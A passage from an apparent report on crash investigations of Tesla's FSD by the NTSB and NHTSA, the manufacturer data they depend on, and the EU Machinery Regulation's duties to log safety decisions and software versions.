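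Investigators can sometimes use logs to settle an important question without explaining the network. In June 2026, a Tesla with FSD engaged left a road in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing someone inside. Within a month, the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reported that the driver had overridden FSD by fully pressing the accelerator. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

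### Records that are hard to get

Even a company with plenty of data may struggle to find the relevant parts. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying FSD crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. In the investigation into traffic violations, Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand in January (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA (2025) also opened an audit of possible delays in Tesla's crash reports. Tesla blamed the delays on a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

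*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that federal records of such crashes are redacted, so the public can learn less from them than regulators can.

The Uber and Tesla investigations both show how much investigators depend on what the manufacturer records and hands over. They are not a fair test of the two designs, though, because the NTSB spent 20 months on one crash with the developer's help, while NHTSA is looking for defects across millions of cars and has not finished.

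### What EU law will require

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, will make some of these records compulsory for robots and other machinery. Ordinary road cars come under separate rules. The regulation has two main recording duties:

| What the control system must be able to record | Which machines | How long the records must last |
|---|---|---|
| Data on the safety-related decisions of software that performs a safety function | Those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection |
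| Interventions, and the versions of safety software installed after the machine went on the market or into service | Machinery generally | Five years after installation |

The version log would help with a problem NHTSA had in the Tesla investigation. When the second stage opened, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released an update to the software that detects poor visibility, or which cars had it. According to Tesla's analysis, that update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

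The duty to record decisions is less precise, because the regulation does not list the data to record or require reasons that a person can read. A hybrid robot could store the facts, rules and derivation behind an emergency stop. The maker of an end-to-end policy might store only the sensor data, the network version and the motor commands, and the regulation does not make clear whether that is enough. Such a log might reach only level 2 on the IEEE standard's scale for investigators.

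Manufacturers must provide both kinds of record only when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and only to show that a machine meets the regulation's safety requirements. These provisions give an injured worker or an outside researcher no right to see the records. The duty to record decisions also does not apply to a robot that runs entirely on fixed, hand-written rules, although its records would be the easiest to read.
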